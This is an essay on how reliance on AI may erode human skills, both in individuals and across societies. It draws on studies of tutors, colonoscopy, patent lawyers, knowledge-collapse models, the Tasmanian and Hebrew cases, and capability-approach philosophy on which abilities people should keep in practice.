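- In a trial with 194 physics undergraduates, an AI tutor designed to make them work actively produced more learning in less time than a class taught on the same principles.
- Ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains lasted for at least a week. Students who used it to explain concepts had larger delayed gains than those who had it write for them.
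- Customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and kept part of this gain when the system went down.

The support agents still dealt with every customer themselves, so they kept practising while the assistant suggested what to say. In the simple model, AI had hardly reduced their *p*, and they had good examples to learn from.

A trial with 133 patent lawyers suggests that experience affects how much people learn from using AI. Over three months, AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, the senior lawyers had most of the remaining advantage and the juniors had no average gain. The juniors apparently lost no skill, since they wrote about as well as juniors who had not used AI. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the system's wording was better than theirs.

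### Experienced doctors without their AI

Researchers can only test whether AI makes people lose existing abilities by studying people who had those abilities before AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 such doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

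In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In about three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the system off. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the doctors did miss that many more growths, some patients will have gone home with one that a doctor would have removed the year before.

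The doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They still did 648 examinations without AI, compared with 795 before, so they had lost less than a fifth of their unaided practice. In the simple model with *d* = 0.2, losing a fifth of one's practice for three months reduces ability by about 1%, but the detection rate fell by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. If so, the doctors still had their skill but used less of it when the system was off.

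The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. The new patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Detection rates fell most at two clinics where they had been high, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

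The results with the system switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before its introduction, though the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. If their unaided skill had declined and nothing else had changed, the system should have made up for some or all of the loss. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Here it raised detection by about 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the system.

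Nobody tested whether the doctors recovered. A clinic could turn the system off for everyone for two months and compare the detection rate week by week. If the doctors had only stopped paying full attention, they would probably do as well as before within days of learning that it was off. If they had lost some of their skill in seeing adenomas, they would need practice to improve. The trial would also need comparison clinics that had never used AI, in case the patients changed again.

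There is even less evidence for other skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved people's accuracy while they had it, but their accuracy on new cases immediately after using it declined over several weeks. The research had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder cases might have caused the decline. Large surveys can't show whether AI use weakens skills either. Riva and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. But people who are bad at a task have more reason to delegate it, so the feedback in the simple model would produce this pattern even if AI had not yet made anyone worse.

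### Judging one's own ability

Good results with AI make it easy to miss that a skill is fading. A person who noticed could practise more or accept the loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the middle one. Those who never asked for help improved substantially between the first phase and the last. For those who did, forecasts based on their middle-phase scores overestimated how well they would do without AI by an average of 0.22 on the scale used to measure performance.

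People do not always deceive themselves in this way. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than those who worked without it, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said this after taking a quiz without AI. At work, they might have had no reason to check their understanding until something broke.

Occasional tests are hard to give because people have to put the AI away. In an early pilot for the same experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter instructions in the next pilot, and about 25% still did. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. These participants were doing a paid task and had little reason to care about their own skill, so people who want to stay in practice might do better.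 Still, it seems unwise to assume that people are practising unaided just because they have agreed to.

None of these experiments with AI measured how long people would need to regain an ability, which is what the assembly member would most want to know about her budgeting. Bahrick's results give her some reason for optimism if she learned it well. A tax adviser who has let an AI system do her calculations for ten years could probably also relearn them faster than she first learned them. Her trainee, who has used the system since his first week, never learned to do them. If he ever needs to, someone will have to teach him, and that will be possible only if somebody else has kept the skill.

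## Can a society keep an ability that few of its members use?

A society can keep an ability that nearly all its members lack, because a few people can use it on everyone's behalf and teach it to newcomers. In a rich country, almost anyone can get a broken leg set, though very few people know how to set one. Likewise, the trainee who never learned to do tax calculations needs only one willing teacher. A society can also lose an ability without any individual forgetting it. If every tax adviser kept her skill until she retired, but nobody new learned it, the country would have no tax advisers left after one working lifetime. How fast individuals lose unused skills is therefore a poor guide to how long a society will keep them.

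### What specialists can and cannot do for everyone

A society may not need many specialists to keep a skill. Suppose it takes ten years to train a successor, and each specialist has a 30% chance of leaving the work in that time. A society with one specialist then has a 30% chance of losing the skill before a successor is ready. With three specialists, the chance that all of them leave is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and with five it is about 0.24%. This assumes that they leave for unrelated reasons, but they may all leave at once if AI cuts the pay for their work.

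A resident who could ask the assembly's former accountant to check the town's budget has what Sen calls a "socially dependent individual capability". The capability is hers, but she needs someone else's help to realise it. Robeyns gives the example of learning a foreign language, which takes a teacher or at least recordings other people have made.

Other abilities exist only while enough people take part. Robeyns, citing Claassen, makes this point about protection from measles. If one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, then by a rough calculation an outbreak dies out only when more than 1 − 1/15 of people, or about 93%, are immune. A few specialists therefore can't provide this protection for everyone else. Similarly, a citizen can help choose a government only while elections decide who governs, which requires enough other people to vote. A patient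 can use a hospital only if enough other people use it or pay for it to keep it open.

Many abilities need both specialists and participants. A hospital needs only a few surgeons, but they get out of practice if they see too few patients. In the assembly, one person can write a replacement budget, but a majority has to vote for it. Hiring a new accountant would therefore restore only part of what the assembly needs.

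### How a skill dies out

Suppose the towns in a region employ 300 budget-writers who each work for 30 years, so that ten retire and ten beginners start every year. The towns then introduce AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper on handing tasks to AI agents, points out that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that organisations are most likely to give these same tasks to AI. The towns are therefore likely to hand over these tasks first. They then no longer need beginners to do them, so they stop hiring.

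The number of budget-writers now falls by ten a year. Residents notice nothing, because the systems write good drafts and experienced staff check them. After 25 years, 50 budget-writers remain, all within five years of retirement. A town that wants to train someone can still find a teacher, but that teacher has spent 25 years checking drafts instead of writing them. After 30 years, no budget-writers remain, and the region has only its manuals and old budgets to teach from. Caosun and Aral (2026), quoted in Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026), warn of the same problem in apprenticeships and medical residencies, where experienced people may lose their own skills and leave too few teachers.

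Manuals are often not enough to preserve a skill, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Sometimes even the experts don't know why their method works. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the staff who knew had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process but could not get it to work properly. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they then discovered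 that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the original workers had not realised. The engineers recovered the ability only because they had the money and the scientific training to investigate. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives the more ordinary example of old computer systems that organisations still depend on but too few people know how to maintain.

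Some evidence suggests that the first steps of this process have begun. Catrinescu cites American payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. But the European Central Bank, looking at youth unemployment in the euro area, says there is not yet enough evidence to blame AI in particular.

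Counting junior jobs could also miss part of the damage. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they work beside. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, and some beginners go to work for weaker experts instead. The next generation then learns less from the best experts, even if total junior employment doesn't fall. Beginners would pay to work with better experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow because a lender couldn't seize their skills. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The result reverses if automation saves the best experts so much time that they can take on more beginners.

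Catrinescu's model suggests that a firm could overlook the problem for years. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035. By then it has lost about two-fifths of its capacity for work that its AI tools don't cover. The dates and percentages depend on assumed rates of progress and adoption, and on the assumption that people become experts only through unaided practice with something at stake. The order of events is more believable than the dates, since a firm that stops training people can rely on its existing experts until they retire.

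### What American jobs require

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, looked for changes in what jobs demand of people. They used O*NET, an American database that scores about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge for each occupation, both on importance and on the level of proficiency the job requires. They multiplied the two scores and compared the results for 2011 and 2025.

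They found that, within an occupation, the required proficiency tended to rise more for the abilities most exposed to AI. But occupations that were more exposed overall came to require a narrower range of abilities. An economist's job, for example, might come to demand more deductive reasoning but less of the economist's other abilities taken together.

An accountant whose job no longer requires mental arithmetic may still be good at it, so these results about job requirements don't show that anyone has lost a skill. They are more relevant to the next generation, because people have less reason to learn skills that no employer asks for.

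The link to AI is also uncertain. One of the two measures of exposure uses the test scores of AI models from 2023 to 2025, although the changes in jobs go back to 2011. The other counts publications about AI. The two often disagree, and the ability ranked most exposed is deductive reasoning on the first measure but physical stamina on the second.

### A model of knowledge collapse

When one person decides to stop learning, others can lose the knowledge that person would have contributed, as well as a potential teacher. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which people need both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case in front of them, such as one patient's symptoms. When a doctor works hard on a difficult case, she helps her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know, but she gets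 credit only for helping the patient. If an AI system diagnoses the patient for her, she has less reason to make the effort, and the general knowledge she would have added is lost.

Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts they share. The next generation's stock, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λE*) + *Σ*²,

where *λE* is what this generation's effort adds and *Σ*² is how much the world changes in the meantime. Without new effort, *X* shrinks because old knowledge goes out of date.

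Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, *ε*. If *ε* is 4, a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%. When *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while actual effort is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2). If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. Actual effort falls only to a half if *ε* is 2, so knowledge recovers, but it falls to an eighth if *ε* is 6, so knowledge shrinks further.

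If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI therefore reduces general knowledge, but knowledge settles at a level above zero. If the elasticity is above 4, knowledge falls to zero when it starts below a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises that tipping point. With accurate enough AI, knowledge then falls to zero from any starting level.

The MIT Stone Center summarises a two-step policy for recovery in the model, which is to suspend AI agents until knowledge has risen above the tipping point and then permanently limit their accuracy. Suspending the agents lowers the tipping point, but not to zero. If knowledge has already fallen below that lower point, people won't rebuild it even without AI.

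Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which all this depends. The best evidence that people have stopped contributing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Catrinescu reports 3,862 questions in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026, down from a peak of more than 200,000 a month in 2014. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. Some of the knowledge may therefore still exist, but it does little to help others with the same problem who can't see it.

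The model also leaves out specialists, since everyone in it has the same reasons to learn. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies include older experts whose main work is to maintain knowledge and pass it on. Their effort does not depend on the rewards that AI reduces. She is right that even a few of them would keep knowledge from falling to zero, but the model's equation suggests that they might not maintain much. Near zero, the effort needed grows with the square of the knowledge maintained, so doubling that knowledge would take four times as many specialists. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that compulsory medical training keeps effort from falling too far, which is probably a more dependable safeguard if it applies to every doctor.

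The model also makes an assumption that matters more for the town, that advice about a particular case is worthless to a person with no general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who has to interpret the advice, but less so for an assembly that simply adopts a finished budget. The town could keep getting good budgets long after its members stopped understanding them.

### Tools that disappeared in Tasmania

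Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the islanders' technology then became simpler. They had stopped making bone tools by about 3,500 years ago and also gave up fishing. Europeans later recorded only about two dozen kinds of tool, and none of the boomerangs, fishing nets or barbed spears used on the mainland.

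Henrich proposed that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain difficult skills. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount that depends on *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, and now and then a learner does better than her model. This happens more often in a large population. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

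−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A skill survives only if this is not negative. That takes about 1,670 learners if *α* is 8 times *β*, and about 4,550 if the skill is harder to copy and *α* is 9 times *β*. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, so with these invented values they would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second. A country of 50 million would also lose the second skill if only 4,000 people still tried to learn it.

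Other researchers doubt that this is what happened. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools have more to do with environment and way of life than with population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, also questioned whether people mainly copy the best expert available, since children often learn from their parents. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

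Perhaps the Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and shellfish were better food for the effort. Archaeologists can date the last fish bones, but the bones don't show whether people were unable to fish or had decided not to. Even if the decision was sensible, once the last people who had made fishing gear died, their descendants would have had to invent it again, with no mainland neighbours to show them how.

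### Languages that people revived

Hebrew, the usual example of a lost ability that a society recovered, was only partly lost. Jews stopped speaking it as an everyday language around the third century and resumed only after Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and other revivalists began promoting it in Palestine in the 1880s. But they kept using it for prayer, scholarship and letters, and by the nineteenth century some were writing novels and newspapers in it. Many people therefore already knew the grammar and much of the vocabulary when the revival began, but lacked the habit of using Hebrew at home and in the street.

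The revival also needed more speakers. Ben-Yehuda brought up his son in Hebrew, but a child needs other people to talk to. Schools began teaching in Hebrew, and Jewish immigrants from different countries often had no other language in common, so they had a practical reason to use it. The revived language still differed somewhat from the one that had been lost. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that Modern Hebrew is a hybrid, because the revivalists brought so much into it from Yiddish and their other mother tongues.

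A society can recover a lost language with much less. Nobody had spoken Wampanoag, a language of what is now Massachusetts, for about 150 years when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive it in 1993. She used a Bible translation from 1663, old letters and land deeds, and filled gaps by comparing related living languages. Her daughter grew up speaking Wampanoag. In Tasmania, by contrast, Europeans had recorded only word lists and fragments of several languages. Aboriginal Tasmanians have combined these into a new language, palawa kani. It has given them a language of their own again, but nobody can recover the separate languages their ancestors spoke.

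### Powers that lapse although nobody forgets them

Refusing to sign a bill takes no skill, so a monarch can't lose the ability to do it through lack of practice. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, when Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, rejected one on the Scottish militia. Parliament has never abolished the power, but a king who used it today against his ministers' wishes would cause a constitutional crisis, because politicians and the public no longer accept that he may. He still has the internal capability, but the outside conditions for using it have changed.

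The legal scholar Richard Albert described a similar process for written constitutions in *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014). A provision falls into desuetude when it stays in the text but no longer binds political actors. In Albert's account, this happens only when past and present political actors have deliberately left the provision unused over a long period and publicly repudiated it.

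An English case shows why this second condition matters. A murder victim's brother accused Abraham Thornton of the killing, and in 1818 Thornton claimed the right to settle the matter by combat. Nobody had fought such a trial for centuries, but the court allowed his claim because Parliament had never repealed the law. The brother declined to fight, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the following year.

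The assembly's right to reject the AI system's draft could survive a long period of disuse in the same way, because approving drafts for twenty years does not repudiate the right to reject one. But if members start to say that no responsible assembly would ever reject a draft, and lenders and the regional government come to agree, the town could lose its credit or its grants by using the right. Members would then have to persuade others that rejecting a draft is still normal for an assembly, and training a new budget-writer would not solve that problem.

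### When the last budget-writer retires

Suppose the former accountant is the only person in the assembly who can write a budget, and she retires this spring. If she still lives nearby, the town can ask her to teach a successor. In ten years she may have died or forgotten the details, but the town could hire someone from a neighbouring town that still writes its own budgets. The town resembles Tasmania after the sea rose only when nobody within reach can write a budget. If every town in the region uses AI to write its budgets, they may all reach this point at about the same time.

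Even then, its position could be more like that of Hebrew than that of the Tasmanian languages, because it would have its old budgets and accounts, and other people would still have related skills. A bookkeeper or a school treasurer knows much of what a budget-writer needs, just as people who could read Hebrew already knew most of what they needed to speak it. It would be harder to recover what nobody wrote down, such as which departments exaggerate their requests and which past savings caused trouble. New budget-writers could learn these things again by making mistakes, though the mistakes would do some harm to the roads and schools.

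AI could make recovery much easier than in the past. When the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, they had no working examples to learn from, but the town would still have a system that writes good budgets every year. A learner could ask it why it raised one figure and lowered another, write her own version and compare the two. She could also practise on the accounts from ten years ago and check her forecasts against what the town spent, so she would not have to rely entirely on the system. Physics students have already learned more from a well-designed AI tutor than from a class.

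This would help less with an ability that left few records. An AI system could produce fluent sentences in a lost Tasmanian language, but nobody could tell which of them its speakers would have recognised. Archives may also lose local detail if every town relies on the same system. A system trained on one town's records might contain details such as why the council stopped salting the hill road. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people's knowledge worse in at least one respect.

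The tutor must also be available when the town needs it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the town loses both its budget system and its tutor, unless it has kept a copy on its own computers. Someone also has to want to learn. The people who revived Hebrew had a reason to speak it every day, but members who get a good draft budget every year may not look for someone to train until the drafts turn bad. By then they may have only a month to produce a budget and no one who knows how.

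## Which abilities should be kept in use, and may people be made to use them?

A town could require assembly members to write a budget without AI every few years, so that it always has people who can do it. Nussbaum's version of the capability approach seems to rule this out, because she wants governments to secure adults' capabilities and let them decide which ones to use. But if people lose an ability by not using it, a government must either make them practise or accept that some of them will lose a capability it meant to secure.

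Many capabilities survive disuse. A woman who hasn't voted for twenty years can still vote, because marking a ballot takes hardly any skill. But the internal part of a capability can fade even when outside conditions stay the same. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, argues that Nussbaum's attempt to separate capability from functioning conflicts with the very idea of a capability. On his account, a capability includes a second-order competence, the freedom to choose between different ways of living. If that competence needs practice like any other, people can get worse even at choosing what not to do.

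### Claassen's exceptions

In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen calls a government's action paternalist to the extent that it promotes a particular functioning instead of the corresponding capability. This definition is wider than the usual one, which is interfering with people's choices for their own good. It covers making a six-year-old learn to read, though few people would object to that. Claassen wanted to know how often a government that had promised only capabilities would end up promoting functionings.

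Nussbaum allows some exceptions to her rule, and Claassen sorts them into five categories: absence of voluntary choice, capability training, capability support, capability surrender and capability participation. Capability participation covers abilities that exist only while enough people take part.

The exception for people who can't choose for themselves covers small children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Nussbaum accepts that a government may aim directly at their health, for example, and not only at their opportunity to be healthy. She also defends building codes and the regulation of medicines, partly because few people could inform themselves about every risk. Anna, who lets AI systems run her life, can still choose, so the exception doesn't cover her. It might cover someone who doesn't know that her skill is fading, since she hasn't chosen to lose it. But a government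 could offer her a test, tell her the result, and then leave the decision to her.

Schooling is compulsory because it trains capabilities. Nussbaum holds that governments may require children to do certain things because adults often have a capability only if they exercised it in childhood. But it isn't obvious why this reasoning would apply only to children. If a government may make a girl write essays so that she can write as an adult, it could give the same reason for making a woman of forty write them so that she can still write at fifty. Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014), in *Educating for Autonomy*, suggest a way to treat the two differently. They think the state should not ask adults to accept autonomy as an ideal, but its schools should give every child the skills to choose whether to use her capabilities. The woman of forty has had that education, so she can choose whether to keep writing.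 Leaving the choice to the individual seems right for most adults, though it does nothing to preserve their ability to write.

Capability support covers functionings that other capabilities depend on. In her 2000 book, Nussbaum wrote that the more crucial a functioning is to other capabilities, the more a government may be entitled to promote it, within limits that respect people's choices. Health is the obvious example, because someone too ill to get out of bed loses most of her other options. Reading is another, since a person who can't read can't check a contract or a draft budget. However, nearly everything people do supports something else, so a government could use this exception to promote almost any functioning it liked. Walking keeps people healthy, cooking keeps them nourished and independent, and having friends helps with both.

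Capability surrender occurs when an adult does something that will remove a capability for good. Nussbaum distinguishes a woman who chooses celibacy from one who has undergone genital mutilation, because only the first can change her mind. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she imagines a state that gives each citizen a penny and offers to treat her with respect if she gives it back, or to humiliate her if she keeps it, and she thinks no state should offer this choice. Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* that a man isn't free to sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give up one's freedom.

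Letting a skill fade resembles these cases only slightly. A woman who has an AI service write her letters doesn't sign anything away, and she could write the next one herself. If she eventually loses the skill, she can probably relearn it much faster than she first learned it. The comparison with surrender is stronger when an ability can't be recovered, for example because nobody is left to teach it.

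### What keeps the exceptions small

Claassen argues that some of these exceptions tend to expand. If adults need retraining and nearly every functioning supports some capability, a government could end up promoting functionings most of the time, although it had promised to do so only rarely. He says how far this goes depends on how high a theory sets its thresholds, how many capabilities it lists, and how far people are held responsible for their own losses.

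The simple model of fading, in which a person loses a fifth of her ability in each year without practice, shows why the threshold matters. If the government wants everyone's ability to stay above 0.6, where 1 is the level with full practice, a person who stops practising falls short after three years, and she would need 60% of full practice to stay at that level. If the threshold is 0.3, she has nearly six years, and 30% of full practice is enough. A threshold could also allow for relearning, since a government might only want her to be able to recover the skill within a month. She may then need no practice for a long time.

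The length of the list matters because practice takes time. If each ability takes two hours of practice a week, a list of five takes ten hours, but a list of thirty takes sixty, and people who had to practise everything on it would have little time for anything else. *Capabilities in a Just Society* (Claassen 2018) proposes a theory based on "navigational agency", roughly a person's ability to find her own way among social practices. A single aim of this kind gives a reason to leave many capabilities off the list.

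Responsibility is the hardest of the three. When an adult lets an ability on the list go, a government can retrain her at public expense or tell her that the loss is her own affair. If it does the second often enough, it hardly needs to interfere with anyone, but it leaves people below the threshold. Retraining is better for most skills. A free thirty-hour course interferes with people's lives far less than thirty years of compulsory practice, and only those who want the skill back have to take it. It's also unfair to hold people fully responsible for losses they couldn't easily avoid, as when a clerk stops practising because her employer gave all the drafting to an AI system.

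### Which abilities belong on the list?

Nussbaum thinks that two of her ten central capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, shape all the others. Practical reason is being able to form a conception of a good life and think critically about how to plan one's own. Affiliation is being able to live with other people and for them, and to have their respect. In *Creating Capabilities*, she writes that if people are well fed but have no power to plan their own nutrition, others are looking after them as we look after infants. *Turning Capabilities into Functionings* describes practical reason as an "activation factor", which a person uses to turn a capability into a functioning. That would be a good reason to put it first, because someone who could no longer decide what she wanted would find it hard to take up any of her unused options.

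Ferdman distinguishes ordinary skills from core human capacities. Losing ordinary skills such as hunting, basket-weaving or coding may do no harm, and can free time for learning others. The core capacities cover knowledge and reasoning, morality and close relationships, creativity, and willpower. As a perfectionist, Ferdman holds that losing any of them is always bad. Willpower has a special role because people need it to develop the rest.

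Ferdman applies this to AI personal assistants that plan people's days, careers and searches for a partner. A person who makes her own plan has to start the process, choose between options and fit them together. If she asks an assistant, she mostly responds to its suggestions, even when they suit her perfectly, and if the plan fails she can blame the assistant instead of learning from it. Ferdman distinguishes this from relying on a wise friend, because a good mentor knows when to step back, while an assistant keeps offering help. Ferdman thinks that using an assistant to arrange a single day isn't harmful in itself if the person uses her capacities elsewhere, and that the danger comes from handing over many activities at once.

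In *The Fundamental Skills Approach to Deskilling*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Kärki and Laakasuo try to explain why leaving the vacuuming to a robot or sums to a calculator seems harmless to many people, while asking a language model whom to date, or having it write one's first academic essay, does not. They say that some skills make up human autonomy, either a person's own or a community's. They count among these skills the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decisions require, and abilities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition.

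The paper gives four arguments for keeping abilities in use, based on unhealthy dependence, the risk of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy, and a right to an open future. A pulse could disable electronics over a wide area, which is a good reason to keep some abilities, but probably not the ones on the paper's list. People without electricity would first need to find clean water and treat injuries. The argument from autonomy fits the list much better. The last group of abilities on the list is less secure than the other two, because what AI can simulate changes as the technology improves. Even if an AI system one day gave moral advice as good as any person's, it would still matter whether people could judge right and wrong for themselves.

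Frederik Anseel, dean of the business school at the University of New South Wales, makes a more practical proposal. In UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI gets smarter, do humans get dumber?*, he argues that the priority should be to decide which skills are fundamental and train people in them. He gives reading comprehension, statistical analysis and clear writing as examples of basic skills that need regular practice, and contrasts them with his father's ability to diagnose a faulty car engine, a skill Anseel himself never needed. The basic skills he lists are much more specific than practical reason, so a school could test them. It is also easier to imagine some of them no longer mattering.

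### Yao's perfect AI

Many arguments for keeping an ability depend on AI sometimes failing, and they get weaker as it fails less. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, avoids this by imagining an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have specified the goal. It makes no factual mistakes and has no biases. But Yao stipulates that it has no authority to decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count or who must answer for the result. People would then still need five capacities:

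- End-setting is deciding what the system is for, and changing the goal if it turns out to be the wrong one.
- Reason-giving is explaining why a result deserves trust, in terms that other people can check.
- Contestability is being able to challenge a result and get a remedy.
- Refusal and revision go together, since turning the system down is of little use to people who can't then change how the work gets done.
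- Participation is taking part in the shared activities, such as public hearings, through which people learn to judge.

Yao uses "capacity dissolution" to describe cases where the results keep coming but people can no longer explain, challenge or repair them. A student hands in a fluent essay but can't explain its main claim. A public agency sends an applicant a correct decision, but nobody she can reach can tell her why the rule exists. Capacity dissolution differs from deskilling. A town could employ a skilled accountant, use a reliable system and give residents a formal right of appeal, and still suffer capacity dissolution if nobody had learned to ask why the roads got more money than the schools. Conversely, residents who had forgotten how to balance accounts by hand might still have all five capacities.

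Yao wants to preserve only some routines. Preserving one becomes urgent when three conditions hold together: the system affects something important, other people treat its output as a sign that a person or institution has used judgement, and those it affects need a way to get reasons, refuse or seek changes. Autocomplete in a casual message doesn't qualify, but an AI-drafted letter that denies someone a benefit may. The town's budget meets all three, because residents take the assembly's vote as a sign that its members have thought about the draft.

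Part of Yao's conclusion follows from how the example is set up. If the AI has no authority to choose goals, somebody else has to choose them. A resident who would be happy to let the system set the town's priorities could object that Yao has ruled out her preferred arrangement by definition. Yao replies that a system that legitimately chose goals and assigned responsibility would be exercising moral and political judgement, which is more than carrying out tasks. That is true, but it doesn't show that people should never entrust that judgement to an AI. The argument is most useful to those who already want people to stay in charge, because they can learn from it which abilities this requires even if the AI never makes a mistake.

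| Proposal | Abilities to keep | What may lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum | ten central capabilities, above all practical reason and affiliation | any functioning that an adult freely gives up, such as play |
| Ferdman | reasoning, morality and relationships, creativity, willpower | hunting, basket-weaving, coding |
| Kärki and Laakasuo | making informed decisions, deciding democratically, moral and value-based judgement | vacuuming, sums that a calculator can do |
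| Yao | end-setting, reason-giving, contestability, refusal and revision, participation | grinding grain, steering by the stars, using logarithm tables |

All four accounts support keeping people's ability to decide what to aim for and to settle things with others. None gives a reason to keep the ability to do budget arithmetic for its own sake. They differ over a composer who lets AI write all her music and loses the ability to write her own. On Ferdman's account, she may lose some of her creativity, which is bad for her. Yao's account gives less reason for concern unless other people rely on her musical judgement.

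These lists leave open which tasks people should go on doing. People exercise practical reason through particular tasks, such as planning a career or deciding how much a town should spend on roads, and practising one task may not keep them good at another. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reviewed research on training in chess, music and working memory, and found little evidence that it improved unrelated abilities. A member who runs a choir may therefore not stay good at weighing roads against schools. Judgement may be less specialised than chess, but if a town wants members who can judge a budget, the safest course is for them to practise judging budgets.

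When people might hand over a task, Yao asks what completing it used to teach them. Members probably learned little about the town from adding up the columns, but they learned a great deal from deciding which department had to manage with less, so that is the part of budget-writing to keep.

### May adults let their abilities go?

Suppose a woman knows that her writing will get worse if an AI service writes all her letters, and she doesn't mind. Liberals have a strong case for leaving her alone. Mill held that people may be compelled only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Begon (2013), in *Policy without Paternalism*, sees central capabilities as a way to give everyone access to what a flourishing life needs while preserving room for individual choice. Compulsory writing practice would reduce that choice. It would also be hardest on people with little free time, such as a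 mother with two jobs, and would let officials decide which abilities everybody must have.

This objection seems decisive if the only reason for making the woman practise is that she would be better off. A perfectionist may be right that her life is a little worse without the skill, but we allow many other things that make lives a little worse.

The case is different if she is a surgeon. Her patients suffer when she can't work without AI, and she accepted duties towards them when she took the job. Airlines already make pilots pass regular simulator checks to protect passengers. By Claassen's definition these checks are still paternalist, because they promote a functioning, but they aren't paternalist in the usual sense. A pilot who dislikes them can also find other work.

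Ferdman also builds a broader argument on the point that people learn to value a skill from others. Each person who stops caring about an ability makes it slightly harder for others to keep it up, and only "virtuous superheroes" could maintain their capacities in surroundings that constantly encourage them not to. Ferdman concludes that people owe it to one another to create surroundings that encourage the use of core capacities, such as public libraries and community centres. In a talk, Ferdman also proposed a political morality that would regulate against AI environments hostile to these capacities.

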